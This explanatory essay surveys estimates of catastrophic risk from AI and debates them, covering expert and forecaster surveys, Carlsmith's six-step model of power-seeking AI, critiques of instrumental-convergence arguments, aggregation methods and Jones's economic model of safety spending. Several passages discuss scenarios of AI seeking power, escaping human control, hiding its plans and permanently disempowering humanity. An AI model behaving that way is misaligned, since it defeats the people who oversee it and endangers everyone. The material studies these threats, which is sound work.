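| 59 leaders in AI safety and related fields | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | 25% |
| 241 language models | 2026 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment | None given | 10% |

The outcomes only partly overlap. Humanity might recover from a disaster that killed a tenth of people, and a permanent loss of control without mass death would count under the question put to the AI researchers but not the one put to the expert panel. A lower number in one row therefore does not necessarily mean that those respondents were more optimistic.

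The AI researchers' answers varied widely around the median of 5 percent. According to Kauk, the mean was 16.2 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. A minority who gave very high answers pulled the mean to more than three times the median, so the survey's headline number depends heavily on whether one reports the mean or the median.

Some critics suspect that researchers who worry about AI were more likely to answer the survey. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader argues that misunderstandings have made the method look less robust than it is, perhaps partly because the description of the 2022 edition was terse. Even a perfect sample would only show what AI researchers believe, and their work gives them no special knowledge of how societies respond to a dangerous technology.

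The tournament, held in late 2022, gave participants more time to think. They discussed the risks for months, and the organizers offered money for persuading others, but few participants changed their minds. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), describes the tournament as the most elaborate and best-executed exercise of its kind. The middle half of the AI experts' answers ran from 0.25 to 12 percent, while three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1 percent or less. Across both groups, the middle 90 percent of answers ran from about one in a million to 37 percent, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero.

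The Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the tournament, then tried to find out why. It brought together 22 people for an *adversarial collaboration*, a study in which opponents work together to find the source of their disagreement. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. Neither group moved much towards the other, so unfamiliarity with the other side's arguments probably explains little of the gap. Much of it came from differences in worldview that go beyond AI, such as how readily someone expects the world to depart from past patterns.

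The groups were much closer about the very long run. The skeptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years at 30 percent, and the concerned group put it at 40 percent. The skeptics evidently thought advanced AI could do such damage but doubted that it would do so this century. Both groups also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might narrow their disagreement, but they expected one of the best to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap between their forecasts for this century.

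The 2026 expert panel comes closer to separating the chance that transformative AI arrives from the danger it would pose, because its members forecast the same catastrophe under two scenarios. By 2030, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers in the slow scenario, but it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks in the rapid one. The median chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 is 0.08 percent in the slow scenario and 1 percent in the rapid one. These figures rise to 1 and 5 percent by 2050, and to 2 and 10 percent by 2100.

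Suppose someone accepts these medians for 2100, ignores intermediate rates of progress and considers the two worlds equally likely. Their overall estimate is then 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 percent. If November's forecasts convince them that progress will certainly be rapid, their estimate rises to 10 percent. This increase is substantial but small compared with the disagreement between the skeptics and the concerned group, whose estimates differed more than a hundredfold.

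The panel also thought less extreme harm was likely. The median expert saw a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster saw a 70 percent chance. Similarly, skeptics in the adversarial collaboration doubted that AI would destroy humanity this century but not that it could do serious harm. Some panelists wrote that they expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into protective measures before anything killed a tenth of the population. If they are right, one can infer little about the risk of an existential disaster from the probability of a smaller one.

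The leaders' median of 25 percent comes from people who attended a meeting about existential risk, mostly because they already considered it serious, so it is weak evidence of expert opinion in general. Several also said that disempowerment was hard to define. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10 percent, attributed most of the danger to a permanent loss of control, and thought such a loss might not make the future bad.

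Dozens of current and former US officials surveyed put the chance of humans losing control of AI at 10 percent or more (DiMolfetta, 2026). Nearly half of the respondents had worked in the Defense Department. In a new survey of AI researchers, more than half wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems (Sandle, 2026). That preference doesn't translate into a probability, since someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 2 percent may want to slow down as much as someone who puts it at 20.

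Kauk gives good reasons not to treat the language models' answers as an independent check on the human ones. He questioned models from 33 developers five times at every reasoning setting. Their answers were much closer together than the researchers' had been, with the middle 90 percent of models between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. But developers train these models on human writing, which includes published surveys of experts, and then shape their answers further. The models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like 18 percent of the time. Counting 241 models as 241 further votes may therefore mean counting the same human opinions again, and Kauk worries that the models could convey a consensus that does not exist among people.

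He did find some variation that simple copying would not explain. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, produced higher estimates, rising from 7 percent for a typical model at the cheap end to 13.2 percent for one at the expensive end. But newer models produced no higher estimates than older ones, even though AI advanced faster over that period than nearly all forecasters had expected. This suggests that the estimates were not based much on evidence about recent progress.

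### Whether the numbers mean anything

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has a method that could justify any of these estimates to a skeptic. One method is to count similar events, as insurers do with car accidents, but no past event resembles extinction through AI closely enough. People have tried comparing it with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these comparisons shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Another method is to calculate the probability from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to work out how often large ones occur, but no comparable theory exists for technology and politics.

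This leaves personal judgment, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record could show whether someone overestimates rare dangers. They imagine a perfect forecaster and a rival who is equally good except that the rival never gives a probability below 1 percent. Under the logarithmic score, a common scoring rule, each would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts before the perfect forecaster was 95 percent likely to have the better score.

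The number is so large partly because the two forecasters in this example answer different questions, so one may get easier ones. If both answer the same questions, about 100,000 are enough under the same assumptions. About 1,000 would be enough if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1 percent. Overestimation of rare events is therefore easier to detect than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. But 1,000 such questions with known answers would still be hard to collect, and skill at forecasting other rare events might not carry over to AI.

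Narayanan and Kapoor also see reasons to expect overestimates. People who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and the forecasting community overlaps with communities already worried about extinction. They acknowledge reasons for underestimates too, but set these aside because they think the burden of proof falls on those who would use high estimates to restrict people's freedom.

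Trained forecasters have done better than subject experts in past research, which is a reason to prefer the superforecasters' numbers if one had to choose a single group's. Todd's comparison weakens that reason, because the superforecasters did worse than the AI experts on forecasts of AI progress that could be checked against events. Their low estimates of extinction risk should rise to the extent that they relied on slow AI progress. It is unclear how much that is, because the skeptics disagreed with the concerned group about much more than AI.

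The philosopher Marco Grossi questions models that build up a probability from separate parts. He examines one by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in which humanity has four layers of protection. AI may never become extremely powerful (T), people may ban the research (C), powerful AI may have goals that keep it from destroying humanity (A), or people may detect and disable dangerous systems (O). Catastrophe requires every layer to fail:

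P(catastrophe) = P(not T) × P(not C, given not T) × P(not A, given the earlier failures) × P(not O, given the earlier failures)

Someone who knows nothing about how reliable the layers are might give each of the four a 50 percent chance of failing, which makes the chance that all of them fail 0.5⁴, or 6.25 percent. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) shows how easily this number changes. If half of the promising ways to detect dangerous AI rely on trustworthy AI, that half is useless once the third layer has failed. The last layer then has a 75 percent chance of failing, and the total rises to about 9.4 percent. The list of layers may also be incomplete. One more layer with a 50 percent chance of failing would reduce the original 6.25 percent to about 3.1 percent, and four more would reduce it to about 0.4 percent.

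Grossi relates this to the distinction in economics between *risk*, where people know the odds, and *uncertainty*, where they do not. Since nobody can say how many unknown layers exist, he concludes that the model probably cannot give even a range for the probability of catastrophe, only an estimate that depends on assumptions about what the model leaves out. The objection applies to low estimates as well as high ones. The unknown layers in his example are all further ways to survive, so they can only lower the probability, but there may also be unknown dangers that would raise it. He adds that an attempt to create one layer of protection can weaken another. For example, a failed ban on AI research might leave people with outdated methods for controlling the AI that somebody eventually builds.

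News about the arrival of transformative AI affects only one of the model's four factors. Someone convinced by the November forecasts may raise the chance that the first layer fails from 50 to nearly 100 percent. That raises the overall probability from 6.25 to at most 12.5 percent, and the other three factors remain as uncertain as before.

### Whether powerful AI would seek control

Many high estimates rely on an argument about the third of these layers, the goals of powerful AI. The argument starts from *instrumental convergence*, the idea that things like power and resources are useful for almost any goal. An AI system with a goal that nobody intended might therefore seek power, and in the worst case take it from humanity permanently.

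Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this reasoning skips several steps. Even if power would help with most goals, it does not follow that most intelligent agents would pursue it, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. The argument works only if AI systems lack comparable scruples or have ones too weak to restrain them.

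Supporters point to cases where training has produced unintended goals. In one experiment, researchers trained a simple agent to open chests with keys. The agent learned to collect keys as a goal in itself, and where there were many keys it ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts that this happens but doubts that it would happen on a catastrophic scale in systems that understand human language and morality. He asked GPT-4o, by his account far from the best model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

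This is weak evidence about more powerful systems. A model can describe the right action in a hypothetical case and still act differently during a long task where the wrong action helps it reach its goal. Thorstad himself notes that a system aiming to disempower people would be unlikely to reveal its plans.

Alexander Turner and colleagues offered a mathematical argument for expecting agents to seek power. In their model, an agent moves between states that carry rewards, and shutdown is a state it can never leave. For any assignment of rewards, at least as many of the ways of swapping them among the states favor keeping options open as favor shutting down, because shutdown is only one state and the highest reward can fall on any of the others. They conjectured from this that very capable agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

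Thorstad's main reply is that counting the possible versions does not show how likely training is to produce each of them. There are many more ways to harm an old woman than to help her cross the street, so most rearrangements of his own values would favor harming her. But he does not hold such values, because his upbringing and his capacity for moral learning made them unlikely. He also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states where an agent can only count sheep and can never leave. The theorem would then imply that most assignments of rewards favor going there. So either designers have an easy way to make dangerous systems harmless, or the number of states is a poor guide to what real agents will do.

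These objections are strongest against people who think catastrophe is likely, but the case for AI safety work can rest on a much smaller probability. Someone can accept all of Thorstad's points and still believe there is a 1 percent chance that powerful systems will seek control, since he shows only that the leading arguments fail to prove their conclusion. He does not rule out better arguments based on specific assumptions about how developers build and train AI.

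His objections also concern only one way an existential catastrophe could happen. Another is that a government or a small group could use obedient AI to seize power permanently. Of the 59 leaders, 43 wanted the field to put more resources into preventing this kind of takeover.

### Deciding without an agreed number

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development and think these would probably increase the risk. A reader of their essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or harmful, and that policies should also work reasonably well if the risk turns out to be high.

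A government has to decide whether to take a precaution even if it doesn't state how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would do 10,000 units of harm. Its expected benefit exceeds its cost if the risk is above 0.1 percent. If a government accepts the other figures and goes by expected value, then by rejecting the precaution it acts as if the risk were lower than that.

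Every median in the table is above 0.1 percent, so the disagreement between the groups does not matter for this precaution. If the same precaution cost 100 units, the threshold would be 10 percent, and the choice would depend on whose estimate the government believed. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strongest against expensive measures, especially if some people would bear far more of the cost than others. They also hold that a government owes its citizens reasons they can accept, and that an implied probability is not one. They do not apply this standard to companies or other private decision makers, who they think may find such forecasts helpful. Donors and people choosing careers presumably count as private decision makers too.

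Another reader argued that even if everyone agreed on a probability, it would be unclear how much prevention it assumed. Forecasters can estimate the risk from an asteroid as if nobody would try to divert it. AI has no such baseline, because companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. A forecast of 5 percent may come from someone who sees little danger, or from someone who sees great danger and expects others to prevent most of it. Forecasters can still estimate the risk with and without a particular measure, much as the expert panel did for slow and rapid progress, so the reader went too far in concluding that probabilities were useless here.

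## Averaging over uncertain probabilities

Someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent may have good reasons to think it is close to 10 percent. Or they may be torn between a view that the risk is tiny and a view that it is large, and report 10 percent as a compromise. In 2022 Froolow, a health economist, argued that people who overlook this kind of uncertainty overestimate the danger from out-of-control AI by nearly a factor of ten.

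### Two worlds and three averages

Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control, and the risk of catastrophe is 0.1 percent if it is easy and 20 percent if it is hard. The overall probability of catastrophe is the ordinary mean of the two risks, 10.05 percent. If AI were easy to control on 1,000 planets and hard to control on another 1,000, we would expect catastrophe on about one planet in the first group and 200 in the second, or 201 of the 2,000.

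The *geometric mean of odds* is another kind of average. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, or p/(1 − p). To average n estimates this way, we multiply their odds, take the nth root and convert the result back into a probability:

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and pooled probability = pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds)

The odds here are 1/999 and 1/4. Their product is 1/3,996, and its square root is about 1/63, which gives a pooled probability of 1.6 percent, less than a sixth of the mean.

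The *median*, or middle value, is informative only when there are at least three worlds. If we add a third, equally likely world with a risk of 1 percent, the median is 1 percent, the geometric mean of odds gives 1.3 percent, and the mean is 7 percent.

The averages differ because they measure the distance between estimates differently. For the mean, the gap between 0.1 and 1 percent (0.9 percentage points) matters little next to the gap between 1 and 20 percent (19 points). For the geometric mean of odds, the first gap is tenfold and the second about twenty-five-fold, so a very low estimate lowers the result a lot. The median ignores how far away the other values are.

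### Carlsmith's six steps

Froolow started from a model in Carlsmith (2021), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which breaks one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps. Each step has a probability that is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The model concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, and that plan with an understanding of what power would do for them.

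| Step | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
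| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| **All six** | **about 5%** |

Carlsmith called the estimate highly unstable, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 percent. He also warned that a long chain of steps can bias the result. People hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so each added step tends to lower the total. When judging a later step, they may also fail to fully imagine that the earlier ones have come true. Because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe without all six steps happening, he regarded the product as a lower bound.

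Froolow dropped the first step to estimate the risk given that advanced AI is invented, and added a step to separate AI that escapes control from AI that people deliberately use to destroy humanity. Froolow then asked people in online communities interested in AI risk to estimate each step. Of the 42 who answered, 14 described themselves as at least marginally expert. Multiplying the average answers to the six questions gave a risk of 18.7 percent.

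### A method from the search for aliens

The next part of the analysis borrowed a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) used in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* to study why we see no aliens in a galaxy with so many stars. In their toy example, the chance that a star produces intelligent life is the product of nine factors, each somewhere between 0 and 0.2. Setting every factor to its midpoint, 0.1, gives a chance of one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 inhabited systems, and the probability that it contains none is almost zero. But if a computer draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21 percent of the time, because a few low draws together can make intelligent life extremely rare.

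Sandberg and colleagues then did this with published estimates of the real factors. They picked one estimate of each factor at random, multiplied them, and repeated this many times. The mean was 53 million detectable civilizations in our galaxy and the median was 100, but 30 percent of the draws gave fewer than one. So an apparently empty galaxy should not surprise us much.

Froolow treated the survey answers the same way. In each of 5,000 simulations, a computer randomly picked one respondent's answer for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers together. Froolow treated each product as the risk in one world we might be living in. The geometric mean of odds across these worlds was 1.6 percent. About half the worlds had a risk below 3 percent, and about 5 percent had a risk of 50 percent or more.

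Froolow explains that high and low answers do not cancel out when multiplied in a chain. Four answers of 60 percent and one of 10 percent multiply to about 1.3 percent, and a sixth answer of 100 percent cannot raise that product. Froolow concludes that we probably live in a low-risk world and that most experts' estimates are far too high.

### Why the simulation does not lower the mean

Low answers can reduce the risk in a typical world without necessarily lowering the overall risk. Suppose a chain has two independent steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 10 or 90 percent. The four possible products are 1, 9, 9 and 81 percent. Their median is 9 percent, but the 81 percent case raises their mean to 25 percent, which is also the product of the average for each step (50 percent × 50 percent).

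This holds for any number of steps, as long as the uncertain probabilities are independent of each other:

mean of (p₁ × p₂ × … × p₆) = mean of p₁ × mean of p₂ × … × mean of p₆

The mean risk across Froolow's simulated worlds was 9.65 percent. In reply to a commenter, Froolow also multiplied the ordinary means of the survey answers and got nearly the same result, 9.74 percent.

The 18.7 percent figure was higher because Froolow had averaged the answers to each question using the geometric mean of odds. Compared with the ordinary mean, this method gives a lower average for small probabilities but can give a higher one for large probabilities. For 60 and 99 percent, for example, it gives 92 percent, while the ordinary mean is 79.5 percent. The answers to the individual steps were mostly high, so the method raised the first estimate. Froolow then applied it to the products, which were mostly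 low, so it lowered the second estimate. The fall from 18.7 to 1.6 percent therefore comes from how Froolow averaged, and allowing for uncertainty did not lower the mean.

The mean also stays the same in the alien example, with 100 expected inhabited systems whether we use midpoints or random draws. The spread matters there because the question is whether the galaxy is completely empty, and the same unknown chance applies to 100 billion stars. An existential catastrophe happens at most once, so its probability is the mean.

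The spread would matter for AI if the same unknown risk recurred. Suppose the risk of 0.1 or 20 percent applied to each of ten decades. Using the mean of 10.05 percent every time gives a 35 percent chance of surviving all ten. The correct figure is 55 percent, because humanity would very probably survive if the risk were 0.1 percent, and each decade it survived would be evidence that the risk was that low.

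For a single risk with fixed stakes, the expected harm is the harm a catastrophe would do multiplied by the mean risk across the possible worlds. About 5 percent of the simulated worlds have a risk of at least 50 percent, and these alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the mean. About half have a risk below 3 percent, and these add at most about 1.5 points. Anyone who accepts Froolow's picture of the possible worlds therefore cannot consistently put the overall risk at 1.6 percent.

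### When the geometric mean is the better choice

The geometric mean of odds has a good record at combining forecasts. In a 2014 study of 1,300 forecasters and 69 geopolitical questions, Ville Satopää and colleagues found that it predicted events better than the mean or the median. It also did slightly better on about 850 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, with an average squared error of 0.116, against 0.122 for the mean.

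One reason may be that a very low forecast is often based on real knowledge. Suppose an outsider gives an event a 10 percent chance and a well-informed insider gives it one in 1,000. The arithmetic mean is about 5 percent, and it hardly changes if the insider says one in 10,000 instead. The geometric mean of odds falls from about 1 percent to 0.3 percent, so it better reflects the insider's knowledge.

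*Average probabilities, not log odds* shows that taking the geometric mean of odds can give probabilities that don't add up to 100 percent. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50 percent and the other two 25 percent. The geometric mean of odds gives each event 32.5 percent, so the total is below 100 percent. One reader suggested scaling the results up until they add up to 100. The essay's author replied that the probability of the first event would then depend on whether anyone had asked about the other two.

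Another reader gave an example in which the arithmetic mean is misleading. Nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million, and a tenth puts it at one in ten. The mean is about one in 100, which makes a cheap ticket look like a bargain. The geometric mean can just as easily mislead in the opposite direction. When the stakes are large, one expert who says "practically zero" can outweigh a colleague who says 10 percent, and one who says exactly zero makes the geometric mean zero regardless of the other estimates.

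Much of the dispute goes away once we specify what the numbers represent. If several people have each weighed all the evidence on the same question, their forecasts are pieces of evidence, and the geometric mean is often a good way to combine them. If the numbers are the risks in different possible worlds, and only one of those worlds is real, the arithmetic mean is correct. A prominent advocate of the geometric mean makes this exception for models with mutually exclusive assumptions.

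One commenter illustrated the second case with a bet on two coins. The first coin is fair, and the second is equally likely to land heads 2 or 98 percent of the time. The bet pays $80 if both land heads and loses $20 otherwise. The chance of winning is either 1 or 49 percent, with a mean of 25 percent, so the bet gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds gives 9 percent, which would lead us to turn the bet down.

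Froolow called the simulated results possible worlds, so their mean is the relevant average. No real person made the 5,000 results, which weakens the case for treating them as forecasts instead, and Froolow only weakly preferred the geometric mean. The 1.6 percent estimate was also fragile, since leaving out the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, as a commenter suggested, raised it to about 7 percent. Froolow considered the spread of risks more important than any single average, and thought even 1.6 percent was uncomfortably high.

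### When the steps are connected

Drawing each step's probability separately assumes that a high answer to one question tells us nothing about the others. Suppose one forecaster gives each of six steps a 10 percent chance and another gives each 99 percent. Their totals are one in a million and 94 percent, so if we think they are equally likely to be right, the mean is 47 percent. If we instead choose between their answers at random for each step, only one combination in 64 has 99 percent at every step, and the mean falls to 2.6 percent.

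Multiplying conditional probabilities does not solve this problem. They allow for the possibility that one event makes the next more likely, but our errors in estimating them can also be connected. Someone who has underestimated how hard it is to give AI safe goals may have underestimated how hard it is to stop a system that misbehaves. For two steps,

mean of (p₁ × p₂) = mean of p₁ × mean of p₂ + covariance of p₁ and p₂

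where the covariance is positive if the two probabilities tend to be high together. Ignoring a positive covariance makes the mean too low.

Froolow checked the effect by keeping each respondent's answers together:

| How the answers are combined | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each respondent's own six answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers mixed at random across respondents | 9.65% | 1.6% |

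Mixing the answers nearly halves the mean. Part of the connection between the answers may come from a respondent's general gloom rather than from anything about AI, so it is unclear whether we should keep all of it. But if we think that one person's whole view of the problem may be right, we should average the complete views, and the first row is the better guide.

### When the chain itself is wrong

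Risk estimates also tend to be low when catastrophe requires every step in a chain to go badly. If each of six steps has a 60 percent chance of happening, the chance that all six happen is 4.7 percent. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares objected that one could instead treat catastrophe as the default and list what has to go right. If survival has six requirements, each 60 percent likely to be met, humanity has a 4.7 percent chance of surviving and the risk is 95.3 percent. Uncertainty about the steps would then make most of the simulated worlds dangerous, for the same reason that it made most of Froolow's simulated worlds safe.

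Both versions may be wrong. Some of Carlsmith's steps are necessary for the catastrophe he describes, but others may have substitutes. For instance, one commenter argued that scientists might build dangerous systems out of curiosity even without strong incentives. When Froolow merged some of the steps, very low-risk worlds became less common, but the general pattern remained.

Changing the model's structure can also lower the estimated risk. In a later essay, Froolow added time to the model, so that a catastrophe could occur only before researchers fully solved the problem of controlling AI. Froolow kept the probability of each step fixed, so that only the new structure could change the result. The estimated risk from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8 to 6.7 percent.

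People unsure which model is right can weight each model's result by how much they trust it. Someone who gives 80 percent weight to a model with a risk estimate of 5 percent and 20 percent to one with an estimate of 60 percent arrives at 16 percent. Three quarters of that comes from the model they trust less. With the weights reversed, the result is 49 percent. Averaging therefore more than triples the estimate of someone who favors the low-risk model, but lowers the estimate of someone who favors the high-risk model by less than a fifth.

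This makes it hard to defend a very low estimate with one reassuring model, however precise. But it also makes the result very sensitive to how much weight an alarming model gets, and nobody can set that weight reliably. The unknown layers of protection that Grossi described deserve some weight too.

### Finding out which world we are in

Most of the worlds in Froolow's simulation are fairly safe, so someone who prepares for the most likely case will prepare for a small risk. But the few dangerous worlds account for much of the expected importance of AI safety work, as long as the work is not much less effective there. In the example with risks of 0.1 and 20 percent, work that removes a tenth of the risk does 200 times as much good in the riskier world as in the safer one.

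For this reason Froolow recommended spending much more on finding out which kind of world we live in. Suppose, in the same example, that a catastrophe would do 10,000 units of harm and that a precaution costing 300 units would halve the risk. In the dangerous world the precaution prevents 1,000 units of expected harm, a net gain of 700. In the safe world it prevents only 5, a net loss of 295. Someone who does not know which world they are in should take the precaution, because the average gain is 202.5 units. Someone who used the geometric mean of 1.6 percent would expect it to prevent only 78 units and reject it.

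If research could first reveal whether the world is dangerous, people would take the precaution only if it was. The expected gain would be half of 700, or 350 units. The research would be worth up to 147.5 units, the increase over the expected gain without it. Research that gave the right answer only 80 percent of the time would still be worth up to 48 units. If the precaution cost only 1 unit, the research would be worth nothing, because people would take the precaution in either world.

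In Froolow's data, the most useful thing to learn was whether people could contain an AI system that tried to take power. Simulated worlds in which they probably could were mostly safe. This question also accounted for nearly all of the difference between experts and other respondents. Experts put the chance of failure at about three in four, while the others put it at roughly one in two.

All this assumes that the spread of answers reflects a real difference between possible worlds, which the survey could not establish. One commenter imagined two people who both put the risk at 50 percent. The first thinks that something like a coin flip in 2040 will decide our fate. The second thinks that the problem is either easy, with a 1 percent risk, or hard, with a 99 percent risk. Only the second person could learn anything from research on how hard the problem is, and they could learn a great deal,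 but both would have given the same answer in the survey.

Another commenter pointed out that some of the differences may depend on what people do. Respondents might disagree about a step because they expect different companies to control the most powerful systems. In that case, people's choices partly determine whether the dangerous world comes about, and influencing who builds those systems could be more valuable than predicting who will.

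## The case that counts only people now alive

Deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe requires estimating both its probability and the value of what would be lost. The most cautious valuation counts only people now alive. Governments already value risks to living people when they write road safety and pollution rules, and economists have applied the same method to AI.

### The value of a statistical life

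Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their own risk of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The *value of a statistical life* is this total divided by the number of deaths it prevents, here $10 million. It measures what people would pay for small reductions in risk, not the price at which they would give up their lives.

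Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes two ways to find out what people would pay to reduce their risk of death. Researchers can ask them, or observe what they spend on smoke alarms and bike helmets and how much extra they earn for dangerous jobs. American agencies rely mainly on wage data. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

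In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this to AI, valuing a life at $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's US GDP per head (about $85,000). If the risk arises once in the next 10 to 20 years, eliminating it would be worth 5 to 10 percent of income a year.

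Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, in which Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP when they faced a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. The comparison shows that people will accept large losses in an emergency, but it doesn't show that they should, and Jones doesn't claim that 4 percent was the right amount.

The wage data are also hard to apply to large risks. They come from risks of around one in 10,000, and someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid such a risk may be unable to pay $100,000 to avoid one a hundred times larger. Jones's full model accounts for this by treating each further dollar given up as a greater loss than the last.

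### Jones's model

In the model, one person stands for the whole population. During a single period, ten years in the baseline case, this person divides an income y between consumption c and spending on safety x. At the end of the period, AI kills everyone with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. The person chooses x to maximize

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption, V is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts it because it lies in the future. The person should move money from consumption to safety until the last dollar does equal good in either use:

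u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c) × c gives a more useful form, where s is the share of income that goes to safety:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × βV / (u′(c) × c)

The first factor on the right, η, is the effectiveness of spending, measured as the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The second is the risk itself. The third is the value of remaining life divided by consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 a year each, so a life worth $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. Jones suggests 0.01 for effectiveness and 1 percent for the risk, and regards all three numbers as low:

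0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

So even cautious figures seem to justify spending almost 2 percent of GDP on AI safety, with no value placed on future generations.

This is only a rough guide, because effectiveness changes with the amount spent. For a full solution, Jones assumes that half of the risk is beyond anyone's power to remove, and that spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of the rest. A year's GDP would therefore lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. The best level of spending under these assumptions is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for a decade. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

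| Change from the baseline | Best spending (% of GDP a year) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| The risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk, however much people spend | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk instead of 50% | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
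| The danger comes after 20 years instead of 10 | 10.2 |
| Future people count, in a number equal to the present population | 29.5 |

The best budget can shrink when spending becomes more effective. If spending a year's GDP eliminates 80 percent of the removable risk, the best budget is smaller than in the baseline because it takes less spending to remove most of that risk.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing each uncertain number at random from a range. The risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, for instance, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65.1 percent of the runs and zero in 33.1 percent. Raising the upper limit on the risk to 10 percent increased the average to 20.7 percent and cut the share of runs in which the best level was zero to 12.8 percent. These figures are only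 as reliable as the ranges, which Jones chose to cover a wide spread of possibilities and did not estimate from data.

### When the best spending is zero

Safety spending is worth nothing in the model when even the first dollar would do more good as consumption. Jones gives an approximate condition for this:

ξ × T × WTP < 1

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years until the danger comes, and WTP is what people would pay to remove all the removable risk, in years of GDP. A typical 40-year-old has 40 years left to live, but only 30 when the danger arrives in ten years. Together with discounting, this reduces the value of life from 180 years of consumption to about 120. WTP is then 0.5 × 1% × 120 = 0.6, and the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3.

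WTP is proportional to the risk, so the left side falls to 1 when the risk is a third as large. By this approximation, the best amount to spend is zero if the risk is below about 0.33 percent.

The exact condition replaces ξ × T with −T × ln(1 − ξ), which is 6.93 instead of 5. The first dollars remove more risk than later ones, and the approximation understates this. With the unrounded value of life, 122 years, the threshold is the risk δ₀ at which

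6.93 × 0.5 × δ₀ × 122 = 1

or about 0.24 percent.

### Years and decades

A simple check casts doubt on all these results. Jones's own slides describe a baseline in which a year's GDP buys a reduction in risk from 1 to 0.75 percent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 a person, well below the $85,000 a person that a year's GDP comes to, so it isn't worth buying by the standard Jones starts from. Yet the optimal spending in the model is 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years, or about $134,000 a person, to lower the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent, which is worth about $33,000 a person.

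The discrepancy comes from the units. The model's period is a decade, so an income of 1 means ten years' income, but the same equation measures the value of life in single years of consumption, as 180. Using decades for both reduces the value of life to 18, which has the same effect on the equations as dividing the risk by ten. The 15.8 percent result therefore corresponds to a risk of 10 percent, and the 8.3 percent result to a risk of 5 percent. At a risk of 1 percent, optimal spending under the baseline assumptions is zero.

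The thresholds also rise tenfold, to 3.3 percent by the approximation and 2.4 percent by the exact formula. By a rough calculation, spending nothing would now be optimal in more than three quarters of the simulations. The quick estimate falls from 1.8 percent to 0.18 percent of GDP a year.

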